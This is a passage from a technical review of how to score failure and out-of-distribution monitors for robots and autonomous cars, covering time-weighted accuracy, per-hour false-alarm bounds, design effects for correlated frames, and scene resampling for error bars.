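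One remedy is to choose a fixed step, keep only the runs still in progress, and check whether the monitor has raised an alarm by then. The clock reads the same for every run of a task at that step, so it scores exactly 0.5. Li and colleagues did this at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each task's maximum length, if at least five successes and five failures remained.

Another remedy keeps all runs but gives less credit for late alarms. Time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues introduced, replaces the full point for a caught failure with

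1 − (step of the first alarm ÷ maximum length).

The table applies both remedies to the same five tasks.

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy at the quarter mark | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.601 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | too few runs | 0.836 | 0.833 |

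On PushT, FIPER did not clearly beat chance at any of the three marks. A low score at the quarter mark may only mean that nothing had gone wrong yet. Scores at later marks are hard to interpret because few successful runs are still in progress. In the sorting task, 26 of the 255 successful runs remained at the three-quarters mark.

The choice of mark can also change which monitor looks best. Li and colleagues compared five detectors and the clock on the sorting task, and 14 of the 15 pairwise rankings reversed between scoring full runs and scoring at the quarter mark. The reversal among the five detectors alone was too uncertain to rely on.

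*SAFE* instead cuts every run of a task to the length of that task's shortest run. This removes the clock's advantage within a task, but the clock still had an AUROC of 0.587 when Li and colleagues pooled ten tasks, because the tasks differ in both length and failure rate. Scoring each task separately avoids this problem.

Time-weighted accuracy did not favor the clock, because the clock cannot raise an alarm until most successful runs would have ended. On PushT, the clock's alarms came about nine-tenths of the way through the failed runs, while FIPER's came about a third of the way through. The clock therefore scored only about 0.11 points per failure. Its time-weighted score was not significantly higher than FIPER's on any task.

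But the protection is incomplete. An alarm at a fixed step, chosen with knowledge of the test runs' lengths, would have scored 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, above FIPER on both. Time-weighted accuracy also gives the most credit to an alarm at the first step of a failed run, even if the robot had not yet made a mistake. It measures how early in the run an alarm comes, but a vehicle or robot needs the alarm before a deadline.

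A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, so a useful test measures what the camera adds to it. Li and colleagues compared two models that predict failure, one using the robot's movements and commands and the other adding a camera-based score. Over 1,248 runs of equal length, the camera-based score raised AUROC by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), less than the 0.02 they had set as the smallest improvement worth having. The commands came from a network that already uses the images, so the test measures only what a second use of the camera adds. An earlier test with 416 runs failed its validity rule because one task had only four successful runs still in progress at the quarter mark.

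### From runs to hours

The same limit on false alarms per run can correspond to very different hourly rates, depending on how long the runs are. A false alarm in 5% of successful runs works out to about 26 per hour for 7-second runs and 0.3 per hour for 10-minute runs.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor that looks nearly perfect. In the paper's simulation, a car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. In some runs, the simulated rain becomes heavier than any in the training data. In one of these runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitor uses martingale tests to accumulate evidence that the images differ from the training images.

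The experiment covered two versions of the monitor, each at six settings, on 108 normal runs and 92 runs with abnormal rain. The monitor raised zero to two false alarms, depending on the setting, and had no misses. The mean delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds at 20 frames per second. At 90 km/h, a car travels 15 to 26 metres in that time. A run counted as a hit no matter when the alarm came, so having no misses does not mean that every alarm left room to stop.

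If the paper's example of a normal run, at 140 frames or 7 seconds, is typical, all 108 normal runs total only about 12.6 minutes of driving, or 0.21 hours. With a true rate of λ false alarms per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ T, so zero false alarms in 0.21 hours gives a 95% upper limit of about 14 per hour. The table gives the same calculation for other counts.

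| False alarms in 0.21 hours | Estimated rate per hour | 95% upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one per hour would take three hours without a false alarm, or about 1,540 such runs. The monitor missed none of the 92 abnormal runs, but that is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%.

The counts also cannot show which setting is best. If two equally good settings produce two false alarms between them, both will come from the same setting about half the time. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the mean delay below 25 frames, and mention no separate runs for that search. If they used the same 200 runs for the search and the reported results, those results are somewhat optimistic.

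Even the limit of 14 per hour applies only to driving like the test's, where a car repeatedly approaches a stopped car. In one normal run, a speed-limit sign raised the monitor's score because the network reproduced the sign poorly. A road with more signs could produce more false alarms.

### Error bars when frames come in scenes

Frames from one scene share the same street, weather and road users, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as separate makes error bars too narrow. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the design effect. For scenes of m frames each,

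design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where r is the correlation between frames of the same scene. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes r as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. The error bar widens by the square root of the design effect.

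The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 labelled frames in 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. In the lidar test described earlier, 918 of these frames, or 15.3%, were errors. The table shows how the margin of error on that share depends on r, using illustrative values of r.

| Correlation within a scene, r | Design effect | Equivalent independent frames | 95% margin on the 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
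| 0 | 1 | 6,019 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,225 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | about 290 | ±4.1 points |
| 1 | 40.1 | 150 | ±5.8 points |

These numbers describe how precisely a test measures a rate. They differ from the effective number of samples used earlier to calculate the chance of at least one false alarm.

For a monitor, r has to be estimated from the on/off alarm, because the scores behind it can be correlated differently. Noonan constructs pairs of scores that are uncorrelated with each other, but whose crossings of a 90th-percentile threshold have a correlation of 0.44. r can also change with the threshold. In one of Noonan's examples, the same 1,000 rows of text data were equivalent to 217 independent rows with the threshold at the median and 621 with it at the 95th percentile. A developer who moves the alarm threshold should therefore estimate r again.

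When scenes differ in length, the correct value of m is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. Noonan shows that the common approximation, the average length, understates the uncertainty when r is positive. If half of the scenes have 20 frames and half have 60, the average is 40 but the correct value is 50.

Resampling whole scenes avoids having to estimate r:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150, allowing repeats.
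2. Recalculate the rate from all the frames or episodes in the drawn scenes.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*AcousticBEV* (2026), which locates vehicles by sound, resamples its 24 test scenes 10,000 times and uses the same draws for every method. This makes comparisons between methods more precise, because a difficult scene in a draw affects every method.

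Resampling fails if the test contains no false alarms, because every draw also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. The limit of 3 ÷ T is then more informative. If several scenes come from the same drive, resampling whole drives is safer than resampling scenes.

For a single long drive, an analyst can estimate an error bar by resampling continuous stretches that are longer than the errors stay correlated. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), on measuring a vehicle's position with laser scans, gives an example with 1,000 scans and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring scans. The variance of the average is 179 times larger than for independent scans, which makes the error bar 13 times wider. The whole drive gives about as much information as six independent scans. Because the errors stay correlated for about 200 scans, the drive contains fewer than five stretches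 of the required length, and resampling them would give only a rough interval.

Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from having few test runs. Römer and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.96 ± 0.02 for FIPER on the chair-pushing task, but the ± 0.02 describes the variation between five repetitions with different random seeds. The test set has only ten failed runs, so even if FIPER caught all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

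The calibration runs also add uncertainty, because a different set of successful runs would have produced a different threshold. When Li and colleagues resampled only the test runs for the movement monitor of Agia and colleagues, the 95% interval for balanced accuracy had a median width of 0.186. Resampling the calibration runs as well increased the median width to 0.269.
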